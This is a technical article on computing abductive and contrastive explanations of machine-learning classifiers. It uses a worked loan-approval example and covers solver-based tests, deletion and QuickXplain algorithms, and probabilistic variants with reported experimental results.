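# Algorithms for computing abductive and contrastive explanations of classifiers

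## What abductive and contrastive explanations are

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's details and return "approve" or "reject". Many classifiers now in use are produced by machine learning, and hardly anyone can follow how a neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees arrives at an output. The field of explainable AI tries to explain such outputs. Most of its methods score the features by importance or fit a simpler model to samples, without guarantees. A smaller line of work, called formal or logic-based explainability, defines explanations exactly and uses automated reasoning to find ones that provably meet the definitions.

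An abductive explanation answers the question "why this class?" with a set of input features whose values alone guarantee the class. A contrastive explanation answers "why not some other class?" with a set of features whose values can be changed to produce a different class. Both sets are minimal, meaning that every feature in them is necessary.

### Classifiers and instances

*Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) describes the following definitions as common in the field. Let F = {1, …, m} be the set of features. Feature i takes values from a domain Dᵢ, which may be a pair such as {0, 1}, a list of categories or a range of numbers. The feature space D = D₁ × … × Dₘ contains every combination of values, including combinations that no real applicant has. A classifier is a non-constant function κ that maps each point of D to a class. An instance is a pair (v, c), where v = (v₁, …,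 vₘ) is a concrete input and c = κ(v) is its class.

A small loan classifier will serve as the running example. It has four yes/no features: x₁ is steady income, x₂ is home ownership, x₃ is a guarantor and x₄ is long custom with the bank. It approves the loan (class 1) exactly when

x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)

holds, that is, when the applicant has a steady income and also either owns a home or has a guarantor. The bank records long custom, but the rule ignores it. The instance to explain is an applicant with all four: v = (1,1,1,1), with class 1.

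### Abductive explanations

A set of features X ⊆ F is a weak abductive explanation of the instance (v, c) if

∀x ∈ D: [ xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X ] → κ(x) = c.

In other words, the classifier assigns class c to every input x in the feature space that agrees with the explained instance v on all the features in X, whatever values the other features take.

The full set F always meets this condition, since only v itself agrees with v everywhere, and nobody would call it informative. Hence the second requirement. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a weak abductive explanation with no proper subset that is also one:

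∀X′ ⊊ X: X′ is not a weak abductive explanation.

To check that a weak abductive explanation X is minimal, it is enough to remove each feature in turn and test whether the remaining features still force the class. Fixing more features can only narrow the range of inputs that could get another class, so any superset of a weak abductive explanation is also one. If some smaller subset of X worked, then some set that lacks just one feature of X would work too. For a set of twenty features, this method takes twenty checks, while checking every proper subset would take more than a million.

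### Contrastive explanations

A set Y ⊆ F is a weak contrastive explanation of (v, c) if

∃x ∈ D: [ xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ Y ] ∧ κ(x) ≠ c.

A set Y of features is a weak contrastive explanation if at least one input x agrees with v on every feature outside Y and gets a class other than c. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a weak contrastive explanation with no proper subset that is also a weak contrastive explanation. To check this minimality, it is again enough to test the removal of single features. Because Y is minimal, any input x that shows Y to be a CXp must differ from v on every feature in Y. If a feature kept its value from v, it could be left out of Y.

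Freeing the features in Y is the same as holding the rest, F∖Y, at their values in v. So Y is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when F∖Y is not a weak abductive one. Both can therefore be checked with the sufficiency test, which checks whether holding a given set of features forces the class. If it doesn't, the test also returns a counterexample, an input with those values that gets another class.

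A CXp names features but does not specify their new values or, with more than two classes, which other class results. Partly for this reason, it is safer to distinguish it from a counterfactual explanation, which usually presents the altered input itself. Marques-Silva notes that some authors use the two terms interchangeably, although the concepts can differ. The definitions need little change for models that predict a number. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, replaces "the same class" with "a value within δ of the original one" and keeps the rest.

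### The loan example by hand

The AXps of the approved applicant are {1,2} and {1,3}, and the CXps are {1} and {2,3}. The table lists every sufficiency test needed to confirm this.

| Features held at 1 | Features left free | A rejected input | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | {3,4} | none | {1,2} is a weak AXp |
| {1,3} | {2,4} | none | {1,3} is a weak AXp |
| {1} | {2,3,4} | (1,0,0,1) | {1,2} needs 2, and {1,3} needs 3 |
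| {2} | {1,3,4} | (0,1,1,1) | {1,2} needs 1 |
| {3} | {1,2,4} | (0,1,1,1) | {1,3} needs 1 |
| {2,3,4} | {1} | (0,1,1,1) | {1} is a weak CXp |
| {1,2,3,4} | none | none | {1} needs 1 |
| {1,4} | {2,3} | (1,0,0,1) | {2,3} is a weak CXp |
| {1,3,4} | {2} | none | {2,3} needs 3 |
| {1,2,4} | {3} | none | {2,3} needs 2 |

In the first row, x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the rule becomes 1 ∧ (1 ∨ x₃), which is true for either value of x₃, and x₄ does not affect the result. In the ninth row, the applicant gives up the home but keeps the guarantor and is still approved. The applicant is rejected only if both are lost.

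There are no other explanations. A set cannot force approval if it leaves feature 1 free or leaves both 2 and 3 free, so every weak AXp contains 1 and at least one of 2 and 3. Every weak CXp contains 1 or contains both 2 and 3. The sixteen subsets of F include six weak AXps and ten weak CXps. Feature 4 appears in several of the weak sets, such as {1,2,4}, but in none of the minimal ones.

### Subset-minimal and smallest

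Both definitions require an explanation to be subset-minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it has the defining property. A subset-minimal explanation is not necessarily the smallest, which is the one with the fewest features of all sets with the property. The CXps {1} and {2,3} are both subset-minimal, but only {1} is smallest. The set {2,3} can be subset-minimal even though {1} is smaller, because {1} is not a subset of it.

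Abductive explanations of one decision can differ in size too. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, give the example of a university admissions classifier with four features: work experience, a first-time application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. An applicant with all four has three AXps. One consists of work experience and good grades, and the other two each combine one of those features with the passed exam and the first-time application. A decision on real data can have many more AXps. Their classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives used 16 votes, and for one Republican they counted 30 explanations, of which the two shortest contained nine votes each.

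The difference in length between subset-minimal and smallest explanations varies with the model. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, computed both kinds for boosted trees, a model that adds up the scores of many small decision trees. On German credit data with 21 features, subset-minimal explanations averaged 9.0 features and smallest ones 6.3, but the smallest ones took about 63 seconds per instance to compute, compared with 8 for the subset-minimal ones. On data from a lending website, both kinds averaged 1.4 features.

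### What the solvers answer

A person can check sixteen loan applications by hand, but thirty yes/no features give more than a billion possible inputs. For most models of that size, the sufficiency test uses a solver, a general program that finds values satisfying a list of constraints. The constraints describe the classifier, fix the features in X at their values in v, and require a class other than c. If they have no solution, X is sufficient for class c; otherwise, any solution is a counterexample.

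A SAT solver takes a formula over true/false variables, usually written as a set of clauses, each an "or" of variables and negated variables. It either returns an assignment that makes every clause true or reports that none exists. In the loan example, rejection is expressed by two clauses, ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ and ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". Adding x₁ and x₂ produces a contradiction, so {1,2} forces approval. Adding x₂ and x₃ instead leaves the solution x₁ = 0, so {2,3} does not force approval. Deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every formula, but modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables (Marques-Silva, 2022, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*).

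An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver solves the same kind of problem for formulas that can also include, for example, linear arithmetic over the real numbers. This suits boosted trees, which predict the class with the largest sum of scores.

A MaxSAT solver finds an assignment that satisfies all the hard clauses and as many of the soft ones as possible. If the two rejection clauses are hard and x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ are soft, the best assignment violates only x₁, so {1} is the smallest CXp.

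Mixed-integer linear programming solvers take linear inequalities over real, integer and 0/1 variables. They find values that satisfy these inequalities and minimise or maximise a linear expression, or report that the inequalities have no solution. Researchers have used them on neural networks, whose layers consist largely of weighted sums.

All four kinds of solver are exact if they have enough time. The practical difficulty is their running time, which depends heavily on the classifier.

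### Origins and rival names

Two groups independently arrived at equivalent definitions of the abductive explanation. Shih and colleagues published first, in 2018, and called it a "PI-explanation". PI stands for prime implicant, a term from logic for a conjunction of conditions that guarantees a formula is true, but would not if any condition were removed. Their method compiles the classifier into a decision diagram and then reads the explanations off the diagram. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 preprint that became a conference paper in early 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva objected that the compiled form can grow exponentially. They kept the classifier as a set of constraints and called a solver for each explanation. The name "abductive explanation" comes from abduction, the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation. Here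 the hypotheses are the feature values and the observation is the class.

A third name, "sufficient reason", goes back to *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020). Darwiche still prefers it in *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023). Darwiche and Hirth also defined the "complete reason" for a decision, which joins all its sufficient reasons with "or". For the loan applicant this is (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃), which in this case is also the bank's rule.

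Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues later defined contrastive explanations formally in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), drawing on the observation that people tend to ask why one thing happened instead of another. They also proved that the full list of AXps determines the full list of CXps and vice versa, through a relation called hitting-set duality.

Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call CXps "necessary reasons" and identify them with the prime implicates of the complete reason. A prime implicate of a formula is an "or" of conditions that is true whenever the formula is, and from which no condition can be removed without losing this property. For the loan, the prime implicates are x₁ and x₂ ∨ x₃, matching the CXps {1} and {2,3}. Marques-Silva insists that CXps are not prime implicates. The disagreement seems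 to depend on whether one means the prime implicates of the complete reason or those of the classifier itself. Consider a classifier that returns 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, and the instance (1,0). Changing either feature changes the class, so the CXps are {1} and {2}. The complete reason, x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, has the matching prime implicates x₁ and ¬x₂. The prime implicates of the classifier are x₁ ∨ x₂ and ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂, which match neither CXp.

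### The guarantee compared with sampling

Methods that work by sampling need only the classifier's outputs, but they give weaker guarantees. The closest to an AXp is the anchor, introduced in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). An anchor is a rule that holds for the instance and for which at least a share τ of the random variations that satisfy the rule keep the same class. *Anchors* sets τ at 0.95 and estimates the share from samples, so even the 95 percent holds only with high probability. A weak AXp requires a share of exactly 1. In the loan example {1} is not a weak AXp, but it would pass as an anchor if 80 percent of the sampled applicants owned a home and, independently, 80 percent had a guarantor, since 96 percent of those with a steady income would then get the loan. In their 2019 work on boosted trees, Ignatiev and colleagues used a solver to look for any input that satisfied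 the anchor but got another class. They found one for 3.0 percent of the anchors on the lending data, 80.5 percent on census data about income and 99.7 percent on the German credit data. In a toy model of animal species, the anchor for classing a pit viper as a reptile was that it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins, but a toad also fits this description and the model classes it as an amphibian. These results don't prove that the anchors missed the 95 percent target, because a single counterexample anywhere in the feature space counted against an anchor, even one that could never occur. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, acknowledges the problem of impossible inputs and reports that anchors do better on average when the check takes account of background knowledge about the data. Impossible inputs affect AXps as well, since an AXp may include a feature that is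 needed only to rule out a combination of values that no applicant will ever have.

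## Removing one feature at a time

Most algorithms for computing an AXp or a CXp start from a weak explanation and remove features one at a time, stopping when removing any single feature would leave a set that is no longer a weak explanation. They don't need to check smaller subsets because both weak properties are monotone, so adding features to a weak explanation always gives another weak explanation.

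### Why single removals are enough

For weak AXps this is already clear, since fixing more features only narrows the range of inputs that could get another class.

Now suppose Y is a weak CXp and Y′ contains Y. Then some input x agrees with v on every feature outside Y and gets a class other than c. Every feature outside Y′ is also outside Y, so x agrees with v on those features too. Y′ is therefore a weak CXp.

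Neither argument depends on how the classifier works or how many values a feature can take. The rest follows from monotonicity alone. Let P be a monotone property, meaning that if a set has P, so does every set containing it. If S has P but S∖{i} lacks P for every feature i in S, then no proper subset of S has P.

To prove this, suppose that some proper subset S′ of S has P, and choose a feature i that is in S but not in S′. Then S∖{i} contains S′, so by monotonicity S∖{i} has P. This contradicts the assumption that S∖{i} lacks P for every i in S.

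An AXp is therefore a weak AXp X for which

∀i ∈ X: X∖{i} is not a weak abductive explanation.

Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) state in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* that most algorithms for computing one AXp are based on this second definition. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, trace the observation behind it to a 2005 paper by Goldsmith and colleagues. A set of m features has 2ᵐ subsets, but removing one feature gives only m of them.

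### The deletion algorithm

The deletion algorithm starts from a weak explanation, called the seed. It goes through the seed's features in some order and drops each one if the remaining features still form a weak explanation.

```
delete(P, seed, order)
    S ← seed                      (P holds for the seed)
    for each feature i in seed, following order
        if P holds for S ∖ {i}    (the removal test)
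            S ← S ∖ {i}
    return S

For an AXp, P(S) means: fixing S forces class c.
For a CXp,  P(S) means: fixing F ∖ S does not force class c.
```

Each removal test is a single sufficiency test. In a search for an AXp, S contains the held features, and the algorithm removes feature i if holding the features in S∖{i} still forces the class. In a search for a CXp, S contains the free features, and the algorithm removes i if holding i and all the features outside S still allows another class. Both searches use the same loop, but they differ in which features they hold and which test result leads to a removal.

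The full set F can always serve as the seed because it is a weak AXp and, since the classifier is not constant, also a weak CXp. A smaller seed saves time because the loop makes exactly one test for each feature in the seed.

Ignatiev and colleagues gave this loop for AXps in their 2018 preprint, with one solver call per feature, but the loop is much older. In their 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues trace it back at least to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and they write that some authors find it implicit in nineteenth-century works.

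The loop also works on infinite domains. In the preprint's example, two features can each be any integer, and the classifier returns 2 if both are zero or less and 1 otherwise. The loop needs only two tests to explain the input (3, 2), which gets class 1. If the first feature is free, the second still equals 2 and the class is still 1, so the loop removes the first feature. Freeing the second as well allows the input (0, 0), which gets class 2, so the loop keeps the second feature.

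To see that the result is always minimal, consider two statements that hold each time the loop is about to try a feature:

1. S has property P.
2. For every feature i that the loop has already tried and kept, S∖{i} lacks P.

Both statements hold at the start because the seed has P and the loop has not yet kept any features. Statement 1 remains true after each step because the loop removes i from S only after checking that S∖{i} has P.

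Statement 2 needs monotonicity. Suppose the loop kept feature i when the current set was T, because T∖{i} lacked P. The loop only drops features after that, so for the final set S, S∖{i} is contained in T∖{i}. By monotonicity, S∖{i} also lacks P. The loop has tried every feature in S by the time it ends, so no single removal preserves P. As shown above, S is then subset-minimal.

Because of Statement 2, a kept feature also never needs a second test. For an AXp, the counterexample found when the loop kept feature i agrees with v on T∖{i}, and so also on the smaller set S∖{i}, which means it remains a counterexample to the end. A finished AXp comes with one counterexample for each of its features, showing that the other features alone don't guarantee the prediction. A finished CXp comes with an input that differs from v on exactly the features in the CXp.

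Some published versions retest features already found necessary. The version that Arenas and colleagues give for decision trees returns to the first feature after every removal. If ten necessary features precede ten unnecessary ones, it makes 120 tests, whereas a single pass makes 20. The extra tests matter little on a decision tree, because each takes time proportional to the size of the tree, but they would waste a lot of time with a slow solver.

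### The loan example step by step

The loan classifier approves when x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) holds, and we explain its decision for the applicant (1,1,1,1). The table shows one search for an AXp and one for a CXp. Both start from F and try removing the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4.

| Search | Feature tried | Held at 1 | Left free | A rejected input | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXp | 1 | {2,3,4} | {1} | (0,1,1,1) | keep 1 |
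| AXp | 2 | {1,3,4} | {2} | none | drop 2 |
| AXp | 3 | {1,4} | {2,3} | (1,0,0,1) | keep 3 |
| AXp | 4 | {1,3} | {2,4} | none | drop 4 |
| CXp | 1 | {1} | {2,3,4} | (1,0,0,1) | drop 1 |
| CXp | 2 | {1,2} | {3,4} | none | keep 2 |
| CXp | 3 | {1,3} | {2,4} | none | keep 3 |
| CXp | 4 | {1,4} | {2,3} | (1,0,0,1) | drop 4 |

The first search returns the AXp {1,3} and the second the CXp {2,3}.

Trying to remove the features in a different order can give a different answer. If the AXp search starts with feature 3, the guarantor, it can drop that feature, because income and home ownership are still enough to ensure approval. Feature 2 then has to stay, and the result is {1,2}.

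For the CXp, suppose the algorithm tries the features in the order 2, 3, 1, 4. Freeing {1,3,4} allows the rejected input (0,1,1,1), so the algorithm drops feature 2. Freeing only {1,4} still allows that input, so it also drops feature 3. With only feature 4 free, every applicant gets the loan, so the algorithm keeps feature 1. It then drops feature 4, because losing the steady income is enough for a rejection. The result is {1}, which is half the size of {2,3}.

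For every AXp, some order of trying the features produces it. If the loop tries the features outside the AXp first, it removes each of them, because the remaining features always include the AXp. It then keeps every feature of the AXp. The same argument works for CXps. Some order therefore produces a smallest explanation, but finding that order is as hard as finding the explanation itself.

### Explanations that allow exceptions

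An AXp can be too long to be useful. In their 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues take about seven features, give or take two, as the most a person can keep in mind, and the AXps of many models exceed that. One remedy is to require only that the prediction hold with probability at least d. A set X is a weak probabilistic AXp if

Pr( κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X ) ≥ d.

The usual assumption is that all inputs in the feature space are equally likely, so the probability is the fraction of inputs agreeing with v on X that have class c. With d = 1, the definition becomes that of an ordinary weak AXp. Anchors follow the same idea, but they use sampled variations of the instance, while this definition counts inputs across the whole feature space.

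In the loan example, three quarters of the inputs with a steady income lead to approval. Feature 1, steady income, is therefore enough on its own at d = 0.75, and the explanation does not need the guarantor or the home. The deletion algorithm finds this explanation if its removal test compares the share of inputs that lead to approval with d.

It doesn't always work, however. Take two features with the values 1, 2 and 3. The classifier returns 0 exactly where one feature equals 1 and the other does not:

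| | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 | x₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Let the instance be (1,1), with class 1, and let d = 0.5. Fixing both features leaves only (1,1), so the share is 1. Fixing only x₁ = 1 leaves the first row, where the share is 1/3, and by symmetry fixing only x₂ = 1 also gives 1/3. If neither is fixed, five of the nine inputs have class 1, so the share is 5/9.

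The deletion algorithm tries to drop feature 1, gets 1/3, which is below the threshold, and keeps the feature. It gets 1/3 again when it tries to drop feature 2, so it returns {1,2}. But the empty set also passes the test, so {1,2} is not minimal. An empty explanation means that class 1 is common enough across the feature space to meet the threshold without any information about the applicant or object being classified.

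The proof of monotonicity fails because a share is an average. With nothing fixed, the share is 5/9, the average of the shares in the three rows, which are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. Fixing x₁ = 1 selects the row with the lowest share, so the share drops to 1/3. This cannot happen when d = 1, because an average of shares equals 1 only if every share is 1.

Testing pairs of removals as well would not solve the problem. Arenas and colleagues give an example with three yes/no features, the instance (1,1,1) and d = 5/8. Their conditions imply that the classifier returns 0 on the three inputs with exactly one 0, and 1 on the other five. Fixing all three features gives a share of 1, fixing any one or two gives 1/2, and fixing none gives 5/8. The algorithm would therefore have to drop all three features at once to find the smaller set, which is empty.

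Probabilistic contrastive explanations are not monotone either. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) requires the class to change with probability at least d when the features in the set vary and the rest stay fixed. In the three-by-three example, varying either feature alone changes the class with probability 2/3, but varying both changes it with probability 4/9. At d = 0.5, {1} and {2} are therefore valid but F is not, so a search that starts from F has no valid seed.

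A cleverer algorithm could in principle avoid this problem, but it probably wouldn't be fast. Arenas and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal probabilistic AXp of a decision tree for every d, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Part of the difficulty is deciding whether some smaller set does at least as well as a given one, which they show is already NP-hard. Ordinary AXps of decision trees, by contrast, are easy to compute.

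One exception that Arenas and colleagues identify is the monotone decision tree, where changing a 0 to a 1 never takes an input out of the positive class. The loan rule has this property. For an approved applicant, fixing a feature at 1 never lowers the share of approvals, and fixing one at 0 never raises it. A search can therefore free all the features with value 0 first. Fixing more of the remaining features never lowers the share, so single removals are enough again.

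Monotonicity also returns if the explanation covers the classifier as a whole. Bassan and colleagues pick a random input x, then a second random input that agrees with x on the set S, and compute the probability that the two have the same class. In the three-by-three example this probability is 1 with both features in S, 5/9 with one, and 41/81 (about 0.51) with none. It never falls as S grows. Adding a feature to S splits the groups of inputs that agree on S, and in a group where a share p has class 1, two random members match with probability p² + (1−p)². This function is convex, so splitting a group can raise its average but not lower it.

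For these global explanations, removing one feature at a time does give a subset-minimal set. If the probabilities are computed over a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time, including neural networks. But a global explanation describes which features generally determine the classifier's output, so it can't replace an explanation of a single decision, such as why the bank approved one applicant's loan.

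### Settling for locally minimal sets

For single decisions, the practical compromise is a locally minimal probabilistic AXp, which is a weak probabilistic AXp that stops being one if any single feature is removed. Every subset-minimal set is locally minimal, but the set {1,2} in the three-by-three example is locally minimal without being subset-minimal.

The 2022 paper by Izza and colleagues computes such sets in a single pass of the deletion algorithm. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) does the same with approximate tests. Without monotonicity, though, one pass does not guarantee even local minimality, because a kept feature can become unnecessary once other features are removed.

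A small example shows this. Suppose a classifier has two yes/no features and returns 0 only on (0,1), and we want to explain (1,1) with d = 0.7. Fixing feature 2 alone gives a share of 1/2, so the loop keeps feature 1. Fixing feature 1 alone gives a share of 1, so the loop drops feature 2 and returns {1}. But fixing nothing gives a share of 3/4, which is above 0.7, so feature 1 could now be dropped too. The loop misses this because it does not test feature 1 again.

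Repeating the pass until it removes no more features fixes this. For m features, this takes at most m(m+1)/2 tests. The restarting loop of Arenas and colleagues is wasteful for ordinary AXps, but it would also give a locally minimal set here.

On a decision tree, the removal test can compute the share exactly. For each path from the root to a leaf, the test counts the values of each free feature that the path allows. A fixed feature counts as 1 if its value fits the path and as 0 if it doesn't. The product of these numbers is the number of inputs that follow the path. The share is the sum of the products for the paths that end in class c, divided by the sum for all paths. In one example from the 2022 paper, {1,3} is an AXp, but fixing feature 3 alone gives the same class for 15 of 16 inputs, so the test can remove feature 1 when d = 0.93.

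The experiments in that paper used trees trained on seven datasets, with up to 500 instances from each. An SMT solver checked every result by looking for a way to free at least one more feature without falling below the threshold. At thresholds of 0.95 and 0.90, between 96.4 and 100 percent of the sets were subset-minimal, depending on the dataset. These figures also cover the single-pass problem, since a set that is not locally minimal can't be subset-minimal either. On decision diagrams, which resemble trees but let branches merge, the share was at least 94.6 percent, so the theoretical failure is rare on these models.

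Stopping at locally minimal sets was also much faster. On the trees, computing one took an average of 0.01 seconds or less, while finding a smallest probabilistic AXp took an average of up to 18 seconds. The smallest sets were hardly any shorter.

For random forests and neural networks, exact counting is usually out of reach. In their 2023 paper, Izza and colleagues estimate the share in one of two ways. The simpler one draws random inputs that agree with v on the fixed features and records how often the class stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the estimate is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − α if the number of samples N satisfies

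N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, 738 samples are enough. A search makes many such tests, so the algorithm divides the permitted failure probability α among them. With twenty features, each test then needs 1,337 samples. The second method uses an approximate model counter, a program that estimates, to within a chosen factor, how many solutions a logical formula has. This method is slower but more accurate.

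Either way, the guarantee covers the share but not minimality. If the true share is close to the threshold, a slightly low estimate can make the loop keep a feature it could have dropped.

The table shows how much shorter the explanations became in some of the experiments from the two papers. All figures are averages per instance, and the time is for the locally minimal search.

| Model | Data | d | AXp length | Locally minimal length | Seconds |
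|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | spam e-mail | 0.95 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.01 |
| Decision tree | letter recognition | 0.95 | 8.2 | 8.0 | under 0.01 |
| Random forest | radar signals | 0.95 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 6.59 |
| Random forest | German credit | 0.95 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 5.40 |
| Random forest | parity | 0.95 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.38 |
| Binarized network | digits 0 and 8 | 0.99 | 28.8 | 10.1 | 345 |
| Binarized network | digits 2 and 6 | 0.99 | 18.6 | 12.0 | 28 |

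The gain depends heavily on the data. A tolerance of 5 percent removes more than four fifths of the explanation on the radar signals but almost nothing on the parity data. In the parity data, the correct class depends on whether an even or odd number of certain features equal 1, so freeing one of them makes both classes about equally likely, which a 5 percent tolerance doesn't allow.

In the forest experiments, the explanations reached an average share of at least 0.96 on each of the 17 datasets. The paper doesn't report how many of the sets were subset-minimal, so the favourable figures for decision trees may not hold for forests.

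Binarized networks, whose weights and internal signals take only the values −1 and 1, were the hardest case. The paper used seven of them, each trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, and tested the removals with the approximate counter. Computing an ordinary AXp took about half a second. Shortening it took between about 60 and 680 times as long, and for the digits 0 and 8 the search timed out on 11 of 100 images. The 99 percent threshold is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it refers to all possible ways of filling in the remaining pixels, and nearly all of those look like random noise rather than digits.

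## Using fewer tests and choosing the order

The deletion algorithm starts from the full feature set and makes one sufficiency test per feature, even if the final explanation has only two features. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, that means 784 solver calls. Researchers who study contradictory sets of constraints had already faced the same problem, and most of their faster algorithms can compute explanations without changes.

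### One formula for both kinds of explanation

The link is a formula with a hard part and a soft part, as in MaxSAT. The hard part describes the classifier and requires a class other than c. The soft part has one constraint xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i. The two parts cannot both be satisfied, because only v satisfies every soft constraint and v has class c.

A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a subset-minimal set of soft constraints that contradicts the hard part. A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a subset-minimal set of soft constraints whose removal ends the contradiction. Ignatiev and colleagues showed in 2020 that the AXps are the MUSes of this formula and the CXps are its MCSes, which follows almost directly from the definitions. The soft constraints for a set X contradict the hard part exactly when X is a weak AXp, meaning that every input that agrees with v on X gets the same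 class as v. Removing the constraints for a set Y ends the contradiction exactly when Y is a weak CXp, meaning that some input that agrees with v outside Y gets a different class.

In the loan example, the hard part consists of the two rejection clauses, ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ and ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃. The MUSes are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, and the MCSes are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}.

An explainer can therefore run an existing MUS or MCS program on its formula. Marques-Silva, Janota and Belov showed in *Minimal Sets over Monotone Predicates in Boolean Formulae* that MUSes, MCSes and several other objects in logic are all minimal sets with some monotone property P, so the same algorithm can find any of them. The descriptions below use AXps.

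### Building up instead of cutting down

Insertion-based search starts with no features held, adds them in a fixed order, and tests after each addition. When the class becomes forced, the last feature added must be necessary, because the class was still open without it. The search keeps that feature, discards everything later in the order, and starts again with only the kept features held. It stops when the kept features alone force the class.

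With the loan features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, holding {1} is not enough but holding {1,2} is. The search keeps feature 2 and discards 3 and 4. Holding {2} alone is not enough, so it also keeps feature 1 and returns {1,2}.

Let m be the number of features and k the number in the explanation. The number of tests this simple version needs grows at most in proportion to m times k, written O(mk), because each of the k rounds may go through nearly all the features. Marques-Silva and colleagues note that a later variant needs only O(m) tests. Another variant, dichotomic search, finds the next necessary feature by binary search and needs O(k log m). Plain insertion is worth using only if the explanation is very short and its features come early in the order. With five necessary features at the front, it needs 15 tests, however many other features there are, but with 40 it needs 820.

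### QuickXplain

QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, discards whole blocks of features with one test. It reduces a list T of features while holding the other features in a set B fixed.

```
quickxplain(B, T, changed)
    if changed and holding B forces class c
        return ∅                     (nothing in T is needed)
    if T has only one feature
        return T
    split T into halves T1 and T2
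    M2 ← quickxplain(B ∪ T1, T2, true)
    M1 ← quickxplain(B ∪ M2, T1, M2 ≠ ∅)
    return M1 ∪ M2

start with quickxplain(∅, F, false)
```

The algorithm first holds T1 and looks for the features of T2 that are still needed. It then holds only those features and reduces T1. If M2 is empty, B is the same set as before, and an earlier test already showed that B is not enough. The value "changed" prevents the algorithm from repeating that test.

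Each call makes at most one test, so counting the calls bounds the cost. The worst case arises when the k necessary features lie evenly spread through the list. It takes about 2k calls to split the list into k blocks with one necessary feature each. Inside a block of m/k features, log₂(m/k) further halvings isolate the necessary feature, and each makes two calls. The total is about

2k log₂(m/k) + 2k,

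in line with the O(k + k log(m/k)) that Marques-Silva and colleagues give for QuickXplain.

### Progression

Marques-Silva and colleagues designed Progression to keep this advantage when few features are necessary and to waste fewer tests when most are. It goes through the features in order and tries to drop one feature, then the next two, then the next four, doubling the block as long as the remaining features still force the class. When a test fails, the block contains a necessary feature. A binary search then finds the first feature that can't be dropped along with those before it in the block. Progression keeps that feature, drops the ones before it in the block and returns to blocks of one.

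The table shows QuickXplain and Progression on the loan applicant, with the features listed as 1, 2, 3, 4.

| Algorithm | Features held | Approval forced? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickXplain | {1,2} | yes | drop 3 and 4 |
| QuickXplain | {1} | no | keep 2 |
| QuickXplain | {2} | no | keep 1 |
| Progression | {2,3,4} | no | keep 1 |
| Progression | {1,3,4} | yes | drop 2 |
| Progression | {1} | no | the block {3,4} contains a necessary feature |
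| Progression | {1,4} | no | keep 3 |
| Progression | {1,3} | yes | drop 4 |

QuickXplain finds {1,2} with three tests, and Progression finds {1,3} with five. Deletion takes four tests, so an example with four features is too small to show much difference between the algorithms.

Progression makes about 2⌊log₂ g⌋ + 1 tests to drop g − 1 features and keep the next one, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Adding these up over the whole list gives the bound O(k log(1 + m/k)), which Marques-Silva and colleagues prove. If every feature is necessary, Progression makes m tests, like deletion, while QuickXplain makes nearly twice as many.

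### When the faster methods are faster

For an image with 784 pixels, the worst cases come out as follows.

| Method | Worst-case growth | Tests for k = 40 | Tests for k = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | O(m) | 784 | 784 |
| Plain insertion | O(mk) | about 30,600 | about 190,000 |
| QuickXplain | O(k + k log(m/k)) | about 423 | about 1,430 |
| Progression | O(k log(1 + m/k)) | about 380 | about 1,080 |

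In the worst case, QuickXplain needs fewer tests than deletion only if the explanation contains less than an eighth of the features. When m = 8k, its bound is 2k × 3 + 2k = 8k, which equals the m tests that deletion uses. For 784 pixels, the two have the same bound when the explanation contains 98 pixels.

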